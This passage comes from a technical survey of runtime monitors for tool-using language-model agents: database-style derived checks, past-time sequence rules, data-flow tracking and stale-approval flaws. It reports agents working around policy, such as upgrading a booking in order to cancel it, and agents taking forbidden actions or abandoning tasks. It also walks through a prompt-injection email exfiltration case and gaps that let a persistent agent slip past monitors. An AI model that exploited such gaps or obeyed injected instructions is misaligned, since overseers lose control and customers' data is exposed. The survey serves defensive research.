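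This risk is realistic because a model can return several calls in one turn. In Kovalenko and Redchych's "tool programs", later calls can even use fields from earlier results.

The database method can treat such a group as a single update, since Martinenghi's updates may change several tables at once. Let one call refund **x** on order **o** and the other lower the total of order **p** to **t**. For C1, the procedure derives three denials:

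- ← refund(*R*, **p**, *X*) ∧ *X* > **t**
- ← **o** ≠ **p** ∧ order(**o**, *C*, *T*) ∧ **x** > *T*
- ← **o** = **p** ∧ **x** > **t**

The last denial compares the new refund with the new total, which neither of the single-call tests does. For order 17, the new refund of 40 is more than the new total of 30, so the monitor refuses the pair of calls.

If the calls run in sequence and a later one depends on what an earlier one changed, the designer can apply After to the last call and then work backwards. The shop's agent has four tools that change records, so there are only 16 ordered pairs, and the designer could derive the tests for all of them in advance. The monitor could derive tests for longer groups when the agent proposes them.

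The monitor could instead run one call at a time and test each on the state the previous call left. It would then catch the violation on order 17, but only after paying the refund. It also couldn't permit the price correction, which is safe only if both calls run or neither does. A database transaction can guarantee that, but there may be no way to do so if the tools belong to different companies. The shop would then need a single tool that makes both changes.

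### How close existing agent systems come

No published agent system seems to derive its tests from shared constraints and a description of what each tool changes. In the most similar systems, people write the tests or the tool descriptions by hand, as Sankar and colleagues did for LeanGuard's tool contracts.

*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives each tool a precondition, which must hold before the tool runs, and a postcondition, which must hold before the tool's result enters a record of trusted facts that the agent uses in later steps. With GPT-5.2, the average success rate on MCP-Universe, a benchmark built from real-world tools, was 57.0% with both conditions, 52.5% without the preconditions and 46.2% without the postconditions. These figures measure how well the agent finishes tasks, not how much harm the conditions prevent. A failed postcondition keeps a bad result out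 of the record but doesn't undo what the tool did. Each tool also has its own conditions, so a shop with a new rule would have to revise them one tool at a time.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a monitor whose technique is closer to that of databases. Its policies are written in Datalog, a query language for deductive databases, and its median decision took less than a millisecond in tests on τ²-bench. But the rules describe forbidden calls, not forbidden states. For example, one rule denies a call to `book_reservation` that includes baggage if the customer didn't ask for any. The rule's author has already decided which tool can break the policy and what to test, both of which simplification would determine. The rule wouldn't apply to a user's own booking script.

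Yu and colleagues automate more of this work. In their compiler, NOMOS, a language model drafts rules using only conditions from a fixed list, and an ordinary program then checks each rule against the tools. For example, the model turns "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that blocks the tool for changing flights if the cabin is basic economy. The program confirms that the tool exists and takes a reservation number, which the condition needs. This check matters because 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the retail rules that the model drafted could not have worked as written. People still have to prepare the conditions (34 for three areas of customer service) and list which arguments each one reads.

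NOMOS checks rules against a tool's parameters but not its effects, so it can accept a rule that reverses the policy. A telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiled rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying the rules on recordings of an agent without a guard. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in runs where the agent succeeded. Simplification wouldn't reverse a constraint, but if someone wrote a constraint backwards, the tests derived from it would be wrong too, so a shop should replay derived tests in the same way.

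Other systems cover parts of the method. According to Yu and colleagues, ToolGuard turns a written policy into program code for each tool and regenerates the code until it passes a set of tests. *PolicyGuard* (2026) points out that this code has no access to the conversation, so it can't check whether the customer agreed to something. *RunAgent* (2026) breaks a task's requirements into single conditions and selects which to verify at each step, but it doesn't derive smaller tests from them. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a register of tools whose entries can include preconditions and effects. Such a register could also store update patterns, although the paper assumes that the entries are truthful.

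Using simplification to derive an agent's checks, as in the retail example, is an extrapolation from existing work. Simplification is established in database research, while the established methods for agents are handwritten rules and contracts. It is unknown how often real tools have descriptions precise enough for simplification.

### Rules that resist formal statement

The main objection to this method is that many safety rules don't look like constraints. A user may reasonably expect an agent not to embarrass them, but no table lists embarrassing messages, so a query can't find them.

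Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, examined how common such rules are. They sorted 126 requirements for agents in customer service, cars and medical records, and judged that ordinary program code could enforce 93 of them (74%). Some of these 93 rely on a forced confirmation or a fixed reply, which have little to do with constraints on records. The closest match to the database method is what they call API validation, such as checking that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it. By their percentages, this covers about 61 requirements, just under half.

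The share is probably lower for most agents. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 safety benchmarks and found that 49 stated no safety requirements and only five had general rules precise enough to verify. They took two of their three sets of requirements from those five benchmarks and had language models write the third, which was medical. All five benchmarks test agents with a narrow job and a known set of tools. If users can connect any tool to an agent, it can make a much wider range of mistakes, and rules against them are harder to list in advance.

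Most of the requirements that code couldn't enforce were rules about tone, making things up, following a procedure, or using common sense. A more precise rule can sometimes replace a vague one. For example, one airline rule forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can enforce this, but the stricter rule would frustrate a customer who wrote "I want my money back".

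When only a model can judge a rule, the database method can still reduce how often the model has to judge and how much it has to read. Let message(*M*, *A*, *B*) mean that the agent sent message *M* with text *B* to audience *A*, and let a language model decide whether embarrassing(*A*, *B*) is true. The rule becomes an ordinary denial:

← message(*M*, *A*, *B*) ∧ embarrassing(*A*, *B*)

After and Optimize work without a definition of "embarrassing". If a tool adds a message with text **b** to audience **a**, they reduce the rule to ← embarrassing(**a**, **b**), so the model reads only that message instead of the whole mailbox. When the agent lowers an order's total, the model reads nothing. Palumbo and colleagues already allow this mix of logical rules and model judgments, since a FORGE policy can call a classifier as one of its conditions.

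The shortcut works only if the rule lists everything that the model's answer depends on. Suppose the rule mentioned only the message's text, and the agent sent a joke about the user's boss to a mailing list of friends. If the agent then added the boss to the list, and new members could read old messages, the joke would become embarrassing without any change to its text. A monitor using that rule wouldn't test the call that added the boss. Some rules may depend on too much of the world to list, and then the model has to judge every call that changes anything.

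*Think Before You Act* (2026) introduces JevAct, a monitor that uses a mixed check. It lets most messages and look-ups through. For each tool that changes something, a language model prepares code and yes-or-no questions in advance. The code checks dates, amounts and other recorded facts. A second model, the judge, answers the questions that depend on the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for the change. JevAct has 86 questions for six airline tools. The judge answers all of a tool's questions in one pass, so extra questions add little computation.

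With JevAct, the share of airline tasks solved in all three attempts rose for four of six agents and fell for two. On telecom tasks, it rose for all eight agents, by an average of 16.9 percentage points, but JevAct also stopped agents from giving up too early on those tasks, so we can't tell how much the checks on tool calls contributed. An agent that persists can still make a forbidden change, because JevAct sends a questionable call back at most twice and then runs whatever the agent proposes next without checking it.

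## The case for checking sequences of calls

C4, the rule on offers, depends on the order of events, even though the shop states it as a constraint on its records. This works only because the shop stores the date of each offer and opt-out.

Even with dates, testing C4 can block the wrong call. Suppose a customer mails an opt-out letter on Monday, the agent sends an offer on Tuesday, and an employee enters the letter on Wednesday with Monday's date. The entry makes C4 false, so a monitor that tested C4 would stop anyone from recording the opt-out. The shop needs a simpler rule, under which the agent sends no more offers once an opt-out is on file.

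### Harm from a combination of calls

Some harms leave no trace in the records. Suppose the shop's agent can also read incoming email and send email to any address. It looks up an order, which contains the customer's phone number. It then opens an email from a stranger with a hidden instruction to forward customer data, and it sends the stranger the phone number. The agent makes each of these kinds of call routinely, and the harm comes from combining them.

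The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. In a 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog, the standard's maintainers conclude that a tool's risk depends on what else is in the session. For example, they say one can't judge whether `search_emails` is safe without knowing which other tools the agent has. Users often connect tools from several servers, so a tool's developer can't foresee the combination. Researchers have demonstrated an attack that combines a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool that runs code.

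The shop could refuse to give one agent all three abilities, but then the agent could hardly do customer service. A less drastic rule lets the agent use all the tools but blocks any email to an outside address after it has read both private data and untrusted text. If the monitor ignores reads, it has no record of them when the agent proposes the email, and the email may look harmless on its own.

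He and colleagues found a different kind of combination in a run without a monitor. An airline allowed customers to cancel business-class reservations. The agent upgraded a reservation to business class and then cancelled it. A check just before the cancellation would have found a business-class reservation. The benchmark gave the agent full credit, but He and colleagues count the upgrade as a workaround that the policy does not permit.

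According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the defences that ship with agents are poorly suited to such cases because they mostly apply rules to single calls or prompts.

### Rules about the past

Logicians express rules about order with past-time operators, which describe the steps up to the present one. Three of these operators can express most of the rules the shop needs.

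| Operator | When it is true | A rule for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| previous *p* | *p* was true one step ago | delete an order only if the previous call displayed that order |
| once *p* | *p* is true now or was true at some earlier step | change an order only if the shop has once verified its customer |
| *p* since *q* | *q* was true at some step, and *p* has been true at every step after it | change an order only if the customer has stayed signed in since the verification |

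The last two rules differ when a customer passes verification, signs out and leaves the computer to someone else. The rule with "once" still lets the agent change the order because the verification happened, while the rule with "since" doesn't because the customer has signed out.

The rule on emails combines two uses of "once":

email to outside address ⇒ ¬(once private data read ∧ once untrusted text read)

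These operators can only express whether something happened. If the shop wants at most 2% of the week's orders to receive refunds, the monitor has to count orders and refunds. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, explains that limits on a rate over a moving period need either a special encoding or a richer language that can do arithmetic.

### Remembering without rereading

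The obvious way to check such a rule is to keep a log and search it before each call, but each search takes longer as the log grows. If every search covers the whole log, the monitor reads about 500,000 entries over a run of 1,000 calls.

Database researchers had the same problem with constraints that refer to past states. *Efficient checking of temporal integrity constraints using bounded history encoding* (Chomicki, 1995) solves it by adding a few extra tables to the current state. These tables hold only the historical information that the constraints need, and the database updates them at each step. It can then test every constraint using only the current state and these tables.

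The updates are simple because each operator's present value depends only on its last value and on what is happening now:

- once *p* is true now if *p* is true now, or if once *p* was true at the last step.
- *p* since *q* is true now if *q* is true now, or if *p* is true now and *p* since *q* was true at the last step.
- previous *p* is true now if *p* was true at the last step, so the monitor stores *p* for one step.

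For the rule on emails, the monitor stores two bits, both initially 0. One records whether the agent has read private data, and the other records whether it has read untrusted text.

| Step | Private bit | Untrusted bit | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| the agent looks up order 17 | 1 | 0 | lets the call through and sets a bit |
| the agent reads a public web page | 1 | 1 | lets the call through and sets a bit |
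| the agent looks up order 18 | 1 | 1 | lets the call through |
| the agent proposes an email to an unknown address | 1 | 1 | finds both bits set and asks a person |

After a thousand more look-ups, the monitor would still need only those two bits. A rule about individual customers needs a table, such as a list of everyone who has passed verification and not signed out since. That list grows with the number of customers, not the number of calls. Many shops already keep such summaries without thinking of them as history. For example, a column that records whether a customer accepts advertising stores the outcome of all the customer's past choices about it.

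None of the reads in the table could break the rule on emails, so the monitor does not need to check them against it, but it must record two of them. An exemption for reads should therefore let the monitor skip the check but still require it to update its record. Which reads it must record depends on the rules. If no rule mentions product descriptions, the monitor does not need to record that the agent read one.

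The monitor often has to record the result too. In an example from He and colleagues, an airline agent may cancel a reservation only after a look-up has confirmed that the customer hasn't flown any part of it. No rule restricts the look-up, so the monitor allows it and records the result, "true". When the agent then proposes the cancellation, the monitor allows it because of that record. If the monitor recorded only the call, a look-up that returned "false" would also permit the cancellation.

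A summary saves space by discarding information. Jaroslav Pokorny, reviewing the 1995 paper, points out that the stored tables can't be used to answer general questions about the past, and that an encoding that kept everything would need arbitrarily more space. This matters if the shop adds a rule in the middle of a run, such as one that makes a verification expire after ten minutes. A bit that records only that the customer was verified doesn't show when it happened, so the monitor would have to verify the customer again or consult a full log, if it kept one. Chomicki also covers rules with time limits, but the stored tables then have to include times from the start.

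According to *From propositional to first-order monitoring* (2013), Basin and colleagues later extended the method to rules about the future, provided that each rule sets a deadline. General-purpose monitors for such logics now exist, and *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* proposes using one of them, MonPoly, for agents instead of writing new code for each application.

When the monitor does not know what a user-defined tool does, it can treat a call to that tool as evidence against a later call, but not in its favour. For example, `sync_records` might read private data, and its output might contain text from a stranger, so the monitor should set both bits in its summary after a call to it. The tool might also verify the customer, but the monitor should not assume that it does.

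### Testing the trace with the next call added

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a monitor for rules about sequences of calls. Agent-C keeps a trace, a list of the calls so far. Each entry contains the tool, its arguments, its output and some facts about the records that Agent-C read just before the call.

One of its rules for τ-bench's retail tasks allows a call to `get_order_details`, which opens an order, only if an earlier call found the customer's user ID and that customer owns the order. An agent broke this rule in a test with DynaGuard, a guard that uses a language model to judge the agent's output against a written policy. A customer asked to return a camera and gave an order number, and the agent opened the order and disclosed its details without establishing who the customer was.

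When the model proposes a call *c*, Agent-C adds it to the trace *τ*. It translates the longer trace and the specification *Ψ*, which contains all the rules, into logic. A program called Z3 then determines whether both can be true together:

allow *c* ⇔ (*τ* followed by *c*) ∧ *Ψ* is satisfiable

"Satisfiable" means that the run could still continue in a way that obeys every rule. This matters for rules about the future, such as a rule that an agent must close every file it opens. Right after the agent opens a file, it has not yet obeyed the rule, but it still can, so Agent-C allows the call. If the agent proposes to open an order before identifying the customer, nothing it does later can make the sequence obey the rules, so the formula has no solution and Agent-C rejects the call.

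The model then has to propose something else. If Agent-C has access to the model's output probabilities, it deletes the rejected call and has the model write another from that point. Commercial providers generally don't expose all of these probabilities, so with their models Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again. The small model Qwen3-8B succeeded on 42.1% of retail tasks when Agent-C replaced only the rejected call, and on 36.5% when it resent the prompt, which also used more tokens.

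Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the 115 retail and 50 airline tasks of τ-bench. A success in the table is a task the agent completed without breaking a rule.

| Model | Tasks | Runs that kept all rules, no guard | Success, no guard | Success, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
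| GPT-5 | airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

Every run with Agent-C kept all the rules, which follows from its design, much like LeanGuard's zero. The more informative result is that the success rate rose in every row, with the largest gain for the weaker model. AgentSpec, with the same policies written in its own language, had a slightly higher success rate than Agent-C on Qwen3-32B's airline tasks, at 38.7%, but about a fifth of its runs broke a rule.

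The rules mattered more when customers tried to cheat. Kamath and colleagues wrote 17 retail tasks in which the customer wants something forbidden, such as a refund to a different account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the forbidden action in 29.4% of these tasks without a guard, even though its instructions contained the policy, and in none of them with Agent-C. Agent-C also added time. Qwen3-32B averaged 480 seconds on an ordinary task with it, compared with 333 seconds without a guard.

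Agent-C assumes a fixed set of tools and names them in its rules, so a rule for a tool that reads an order doesn't apply to a user's script that reads the same order. To cover the script, the monitor would need a footprint for each tool.

### Checking the plan before the first call

Agent-C can't make an agent close a file. If the agent stops with a file still open, Agent-C can only mark the run as having ended in error. All monitors that work call by call have this problem. *VIGIL* (2026), which describes a monitor for the skills that users add to agents, cites Fred Schneider's classic result that call-by-call monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that an agent breaks at some definite step. A rule that an agent must read a file back after writing it is not a safety property, because the agent could always do so later.

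Soteria, the system by He and colleagues, deals with this by checking a whole plan before the agent calls any tool. The model writes the plan as a guarded transition system, a diagram of stages connected by arrows. Each arrow stands for at most one action, usually a tool call, and may have a guard, a condition that must be true before the agent can follow it. In one example, the agent looks up a reservation and calculates how long ago the customer made it. One arrow leads to cancellation if the reservation is at most 24 hours old, and the other leads to a refusal if it is older.

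Nobody knows yet what the tools will return, so the check relies on a contract for each tool, with a precondition on its arguments and a postcondition on its result. Soteria follows every path through the plan and collects what must be true at each stage, given the guards and postconditions on the way. It then has Dafny, a program that verifies software automatically, try to prove that:

- every call satisfies its tool's precondition;
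- the agent can reach every stage and always has a way forward from it;
- every path obeys all the sequence rules.

For the sequence rules, Soteria adds an imaginary log to the proof, with a numbered entry for each relevant call. Earlier calls have smaller numbers. Before cancelling a reservation, the agent in the airline example must also confirm that the customer hasn't flown any part of it. The plan omits this step, so the log on the path to cancellation contains a cancellation but no such confirmation, and the proof fails. The model receives the reason and can revise the plan up to eight times. The same method covers actions that must happen later. If the agent must read back every file it writes, Dafny rejects any plan with a path that ends before the agent has done so.

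Long plans are hard to get right, so the model can build them from sub-plans for standard procedures such as a refund. Soteria verifies each sub-plan separately and then treats it like a tool with a contract. In a test on airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed verification with sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

Soteria verifies plans but still needs a monitor. The model may fail to produce a plan that passes, in which case Soteria uses the best one it has. The agent may also depart from a good plan, and sometimes it should. For example, a customer who is cancelling one reservation may ask about another, and looking it up is harmless even though it isn't in the plan. Soteria therefore normally treats the plan as guidance, and a monitor checks each proposed call against the trace, much as Agent-C does but without a solver. Soteria also compares each result with the tool's postcondition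 and stops the run if they conflict, because the proof depends on the postcondition being true.

### What the plan adds

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with files and other tools. They used four models, from GPT-5.4-mini to Claude Opus 4.6. No run with Soteria broke a rule, whereas each of the four alternatives, which included AgentSpec and an agent with no guard, broke at least one rule in at least 7% of runs for every model and benchmark. Soteria also completed more tasks without a violation, beating the best alternative by 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark. The largest lead was with Claude Opus 4.6 on retail tasks, at 90.4% versus 46.5%.

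The monitor improved rule-keeping more than verifying the plan did. With GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks, the agent kept the rules in 74% of runs with an unverified plan and in 80% when Soteria verified the plan. Only the monitor raised this to 100%.

The plan probably helps most by getting agents to finish their tasks. Without one, Claude Opus 4.6 often collected all the information it needed for a retail task and then passed the customer to a human. In one case, it made 11 look-ups for an exchange but never carried it out. The size of this benefit is uncertain, however, because He et al. did not test the monitor without a plan.

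Some of the gains may also be smaller than they look. The main results come from one attempt per task. He and colleagues also ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing only three revisions per plan. Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. On Toolathlon, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of tasks with no guard and 18.6% with Soteria. Soteria comes out ahead there only because most of the unguarded completions broke a rule.

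Planning is expensive in a conversation because Soteria makes a new plan each time the customer replies. With GPT-5.4-mini, the average airline task cost 12.5 cents instead of 3.1. On Toolathlon, where one plan is enough for the whole task, Soteria was cheaper than an unguarded agent for all four models.

The guarantee also covers only the rules someone wrote down. Formalizing the policies took He and colleagues a few hours per benchmark, and they corrected some rules and added others while reviewing the results. Their rule for cancellations still seems to have a gap. It allows a cancellation after a look-up that showed business class, so an agent could upgrade the reservation, look it up again and then cancel. Closing the gap would take another sequence rule, such as one that stops the agent from relying on a cabin class it changed itself.

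### Rules about where data came from

The rule against emailing outsiders after reading private data and untrusted text would often interrupt the shop's agent for no good reason. The agent reads customers' emails and orders all day, so both bits would nearly always be set. The shop wants to allow an email about opening hours but block one that contains another customer's phone number. To enforce that, the monitor has to track where the email's contents came from.

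In 2026, DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, published Data Flow Control, a method for rules of this kind. Its example is an agent that prepares tax returns by copying business expenses from a table of receipts to a table of deductions. One rule limits the deduction for meals to 50%. The deductions table doesn't record which expenses were meals, so a check on that table alone can't enforce the limit. A denial that matched each deduction with its receipt could enforce it, so this rule doesn't require tracking the data.

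Another rule requires the agent to take every deduction from a real receipt. Suppose one agent copies a receipt for 80 dollars, and another invents an expense that happens to have the same number and amount. The tables end up identical, so no constraint on the state can distinguish the two cases. Data Flow Control rejects the invented expense because it requires the command that writes the deduction to read from the receipts table.

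Recording the origin of every row can make a query a hundred or more times slower. DAPLab avoids this by rewriting each query before it runs, so that the database tests the rule while it computes the result. In one benchmark, adding the rule increased a query's running time from 100 milliseconds to 100.11.

Two frontier language models did badly when DAPLab asked them to check the data flow. DAPLab gave them a description of the rule on meals, a query and its results. In each setting, five of the ten queries broke the rule. The models were right at most half the time, no better than guessing, and GPT-5.5 reached that level by rejecting every query. The test was small, but the failure is plausible because neither the query nor its results show which receipts contributed to which deduction.

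So far, Data Flow Control works only within a single database query. If an agent copies receipts to a temporary table and later moves them from there to the deductions, the rules don't track the data across both steps. DAPLab is working on tracking data across queries and from one tool to another.

The second problem is harder, because the data passes through the model. If the agent reads a total with one tool and types it into a call to another, no query connects the two. Soteria partly solves this. Its plans store tool results in named variables, and it tracks which tools contributed to each variable, so a rule can require that a refund's amount come from a reservation look-up. But when it verifies a plan, it tracks only the tool, not the individual call. A plan that looked up two reservations could apparently refund the first with the second one's amount.

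When the model retypes data, a monitor can compare values, as Sah and colleagues suggest for identifiers. This doesn't work when the model summarizes or rewords what it has read, since a summary of a customer's complaint may share no phrases with the original. The monitor then has to treat anything the model writes as possibly drawing on everything it has read, so it can rely only on the two bits, which produce false alarms.

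## When a passed check has to be repeated

Every method of reducing the number of checks depends on the result of an earlier check. A monitor that skips look-ups depends on the records already being valid, and a derived test depends on the same for every record that the call doesn't change. A monitor for sequences accepts one verification at the start of a conversation for every later change to the customer's orders.

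How long a passed check stays valid depends on the method. If the monitor has only effect classes, the check is valid until the next call that changes anything. With simplification, it is valid until a change that could break that rule. For sequence rules, it depends on the operator. A condition with "once" stays true permanently, but one with "since" can become false again.

In each case, the monitor counts only the changes it intercepts, but employees, scheduled programs and other companies' agents may change the same records. These changes may even happen between the monitor allowing a call and the tool running. That gap is several minutes if a person has to approve the call.

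### What makes a verdict out of date

A verdict holds until something it depended on changes. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027) propose a rule of this kind in *Tracking State Footprints*, to decide which finished work a team of agents can keep when its plan changes. Footprints make the rule precise. Let *R* be the set of resources that a check read, and *W* the set of resources that anyone has written since. The monitor has to repeat the check if the two sets overlap:

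repeat the check ⇔ *R* ∩ *W* ≠ ∅

Suppose the shop's agent wants to refund 40 on order 17. The check reads the order's total and looks for earlier refunds on the order. If someone then lowers that total, deletes the order or issues another refund on it, the check has to be repeated. A change to order 18 or an offer to the customer doesn't require a new check. A call to `sync_records` always does, because the monitor has to treat it as writing to everything.

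An overlap shows only that the verdict may have changed. If someone raises the total of order 17 to 60, a refund of 40 is still fine, and repeating the check wastes one query. Missing an overlap is worse, because the monitor then relies on a verdict that may be wrong.

The shop can use version numbers to detect overlaps. Its database raises an order's number whenever someone changes the order, and the monitor compares the number at the time of the check with the number just before the refund. But the check also relied on the order having no refund, and a record that doesn't exist has no version number. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) warns that row versions alone miss additions of this kind. The shop can detect them by also raising the order's number whenever someone adds a refund to it.

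*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a coarser method. Each authorization carries the number of the epoch in which the system issued it, and the system rejects the authorization if the epoch has changed since. This works without footprints, but starting a new epoch can invalidate authorizations unaffected by the change that prompted it.

### A refund and a lower total

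In an earlier example, one agent proposed two calls in the same turn, a refund of 40 on order 17 and a reduction of the order's total from 50 to 30. The monitor could test those calls as a pair. If two different agents propose them, the monitor may never receive them together.

| Time | What happens | Order 17 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Agent A proposes the refund. It passes, because 40 is less than 50 and there is no earlier refund. The monitor asks a manager to approve. | total 50, no refund |
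| 10:02 | Agent B proposes the lower total. It passes, because there is no refund to compare it with, and the tool runs. | total 30, no refund |
| 10:05 | The manager approves, and the tool pays the refund. | total 30, refund 40 |

Both verdicts were correct when the monitor gave them, but the order now violates C1. B's write to order 17 overlaps with what A's check read, so by the rule above the monitor should have repeated A's check at 10:05.

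Repeating the check just before the refund leaves B less time to act, but B could still act between the second check and the refund. The database has to test the order and record the refund in a single step, during which nobody else can change the order. The shop should send the money only after that step. Once the refund is on record, B's proposal to lower the total to 30 fails its own test.

*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports the same flaw in a coding agent with several sessions. One session queued a change to a file and waited for approval. Meanwhile, another session got approval for its change and saved a newer version of the file. When the first session's change was approved, the software confirmed the user, path, operation and permission but didn't check the file's version, so it overwrote the newer work. In a separate controlled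 test, tying each approval to a file version blocked all 160 conflicting overwrites.

Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studied it in language-model agents with a benchmark of 66 tasks. According to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), three defences together reduced the share of runs with such a flaw only from 12% to 8%. The defences were rewriting the prompt, monitoring the state for changes, and fusing tools so that the check and the action happen in one call.

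Blocking an outdated call prevents harm but may leave the task unfinished. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) tested this by changing the policy after agents had read it. Agents that acted on the old policy took a forbidden action in 120 of 240 cases. When agents reread the policy and made a new proposal, they took one forbidden action and completed all 120 actions that the new policy allowed. With a version check on the old proposals, agents completed none of those 120 actions, because they were still proposing what the old policy had called for. After a call is blocked, the agent therefore needs to learn what changed and reconsider its proposal instead of just retrying it.

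### Approvals that expire while the record stays the same

Version numbers on records don't cover everything a verdict depends on. In an example from *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), an agent prepares a software release, and the owner then withdraws the only approval for it. The files and their destination are unchanged, so a version check passes and the release goes out.

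Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for flaws, all since fixed, in three agent products in use. In 12 of them, the approval had never covered what the agent did. In the other five, the approval remained in force after the facts behind it changed, such as when a script was rewritten or a policy became stricter. Repeating a check would have helped only with those five.

Checking the approval and the version separately can also be a mistake. Suppose a manager approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. After the ticket moves to version 8, the manager approves a change to that version too, but then withdraws the second approval. A monitor that checks for a live approval finds the first one, and a separate check for an approval that names the current version finds the second. Both checks pass, but no live approval covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro therefore requires one complete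 justification that ties the approval to the version and the exact action.

The approval and the record often belong to different services, which makes it difficult to check the approval and write the record in a single step. Santos-Grueiro solves this with a reservation. The approval service issues a single-use, short-lived permit for one exact action, and the service that holds the record uses up the permit in the same step as the write. On average, the monitor added less than a millisecond to a path that took about 50 milliseconds.

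Agents don't reliably notice such changes themselves. Santos-Grueiro tested five models with the authorization rule in their prompt. When they weren't notified of a change, all five mostly went ahead without authority, even when they had a tool that would have revealed the change. Prompt notices prevented nearly all of these actions by the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but fewer by Qwen and Gemma.

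Rechecking by asking a person can be risky if it happens too often. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that people who get too many requests start to grant broad, lasting approvals, which are the most likely to become outdated.

### Checking again at the moment of commitment

He and Yu built a gate that checks all of an agent's inputs again when its action becomes permanent. Their example is a purchasing agent whose decision depends on four kinds of input:

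- data, such as the current inventory;
- evidence, such as a supplier's certificate;
- policy, such as a spending limit;
- authority, such as a manager's approval.

The gate checks both that the contents of the evidence are unchanged and that its issuer still considers it valid. The second check is needed because an issuer can replace or revoke a certificate without changing the text the agent read.

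In strict mode, the gate rejects the action if any input has changed. In compatible mode, it evaluates the action again on all the current inputs together, because testing each change separately could miss a problem. Suppose an agent orders 60 units when the company has 20 already on order and a limit of 100 in total. If the amount already on order rises to 35, the total of 95 is within the limit. If the limit instead falls to 80, the original total of 80 is still allowed. If both change, the total of 95 exceeds the limit of 80.

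He and Yu compared the two modes with an ordinary database and with a simpler gate that checks only declared database records. They wrote 28 scenarios, or histories, in which something goes wrong, and ran each one 100 times. The main results concern changes between the agent's decision and its action:

| What changed | Database only | Simpler gate | Strict mode | Compatible mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
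| a database record | accepted in 48.3% of runs | rejected if declared | rejected | evaluated again |
| the issuer's choice of certificate | accepted in all runs | accepted | rejected | evaluated again |
| the policy | accepted in all runs | accepted | rejected | evaluated again |
| the approval | accepted in all runs | accepted | rejected | rejected if revoked |

The database used its strictest isolation setting, which makes simultaneous transactions behave as if they ran one after another. This didn't help because the agent had read the records earlier, outside the transaction that wrote the change.

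He and Yu report that anomalies got through in 41.2% of cases with the database alone, 18.5% with the simpler gate and none with either mode of their own gate. These totals need some caution, partly because only seven of the 28 histories have results for all four configurations. The other 21 test the new gate's own machinery, such as its response to a forged or reused permit. With the database alone, the failure rates for the seven fully compared histories average about 60%, even if the two without a stated rate count as zero, so the 41.2% must come from some other weighting.

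The zero is also doubtful for the compatible mode. In one history, the agent orders 60 units while the amount already on order rises to 45 and the limit falls to 80. The compatible mode accepted the order in every run, and He and Yu count this as correct on the grounds that 60 + 45 is at most 80, but the sum is 105. Elsewhere, they use the same numbers as an example of an order that the gate should reject. Either the numbers are misprints or the gate let through an order that broke the limit.

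The gate added an average of 3.22 milliseconds per action, which is small compared with the 1.4 seconds that the simulated agents took to reason. When He and Yu changed the inputs of 20% of the actions, the strict mode completed 80.1% of all actions and the compatible mode completed 92.8%. Rejecting every outdated decision therefore blocks many actions that are still acceptable.

### Agents that read more than anyone planned

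To recheck an agent's inputs, the monitor needs a record of them. He and Yu's design passes every input through trusted software that records it. Mraz and colleagues suggest something similar for teams of agents working at the same time. They would record everything an agent receives from its tools and its instructions, because no plan can list in advance what it will read. Under their proposal, two tasks conflict if one writes something that the other reads or writes.

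Comparing only what the agents write can miss conflicts. In one of the paper's examples, an agent finds no uses of an attribute in a program and deletes its definition, while another agent sees the definition and adds a use. The agents edit different files, so the edits merge without an error, but the program now refers to an attribute that doesn't exist. A record of what each agent had read would reveal the conflict.

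Mraz and colleagues tried different ways of scheduling agents on a change to Django, a large web framework. Running some tasks in parallel, in the order the plan required, took about 40% less time than running them one by one, but the agents overwrote each other's work or relied on code that another agent had removed. The researchers then gave the failed plan back to the planning model, which identified the missed dependencies. The new plan succeeded and was still 1.23 times as fast as running the tasks one by one. So ordering conflicting tasks can work, but the model found the conflicts after a failure. Automatic tracking across an agent's memory, its team's plan and outside services is still a proposal.

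The proposal also depends on what the tools support. Mraz and colleagues want outside services to accept conditional writes, such as "record this refund only if the order is still at version 12", but a script like `sync_records` probably has no argument for such a condition.

### Testing before or after the call

A pre-test's result can become outdated because the test runs before the call. A post-test avoids this because it examines the state the call produced, but it helps only if the monitor can undo the call.

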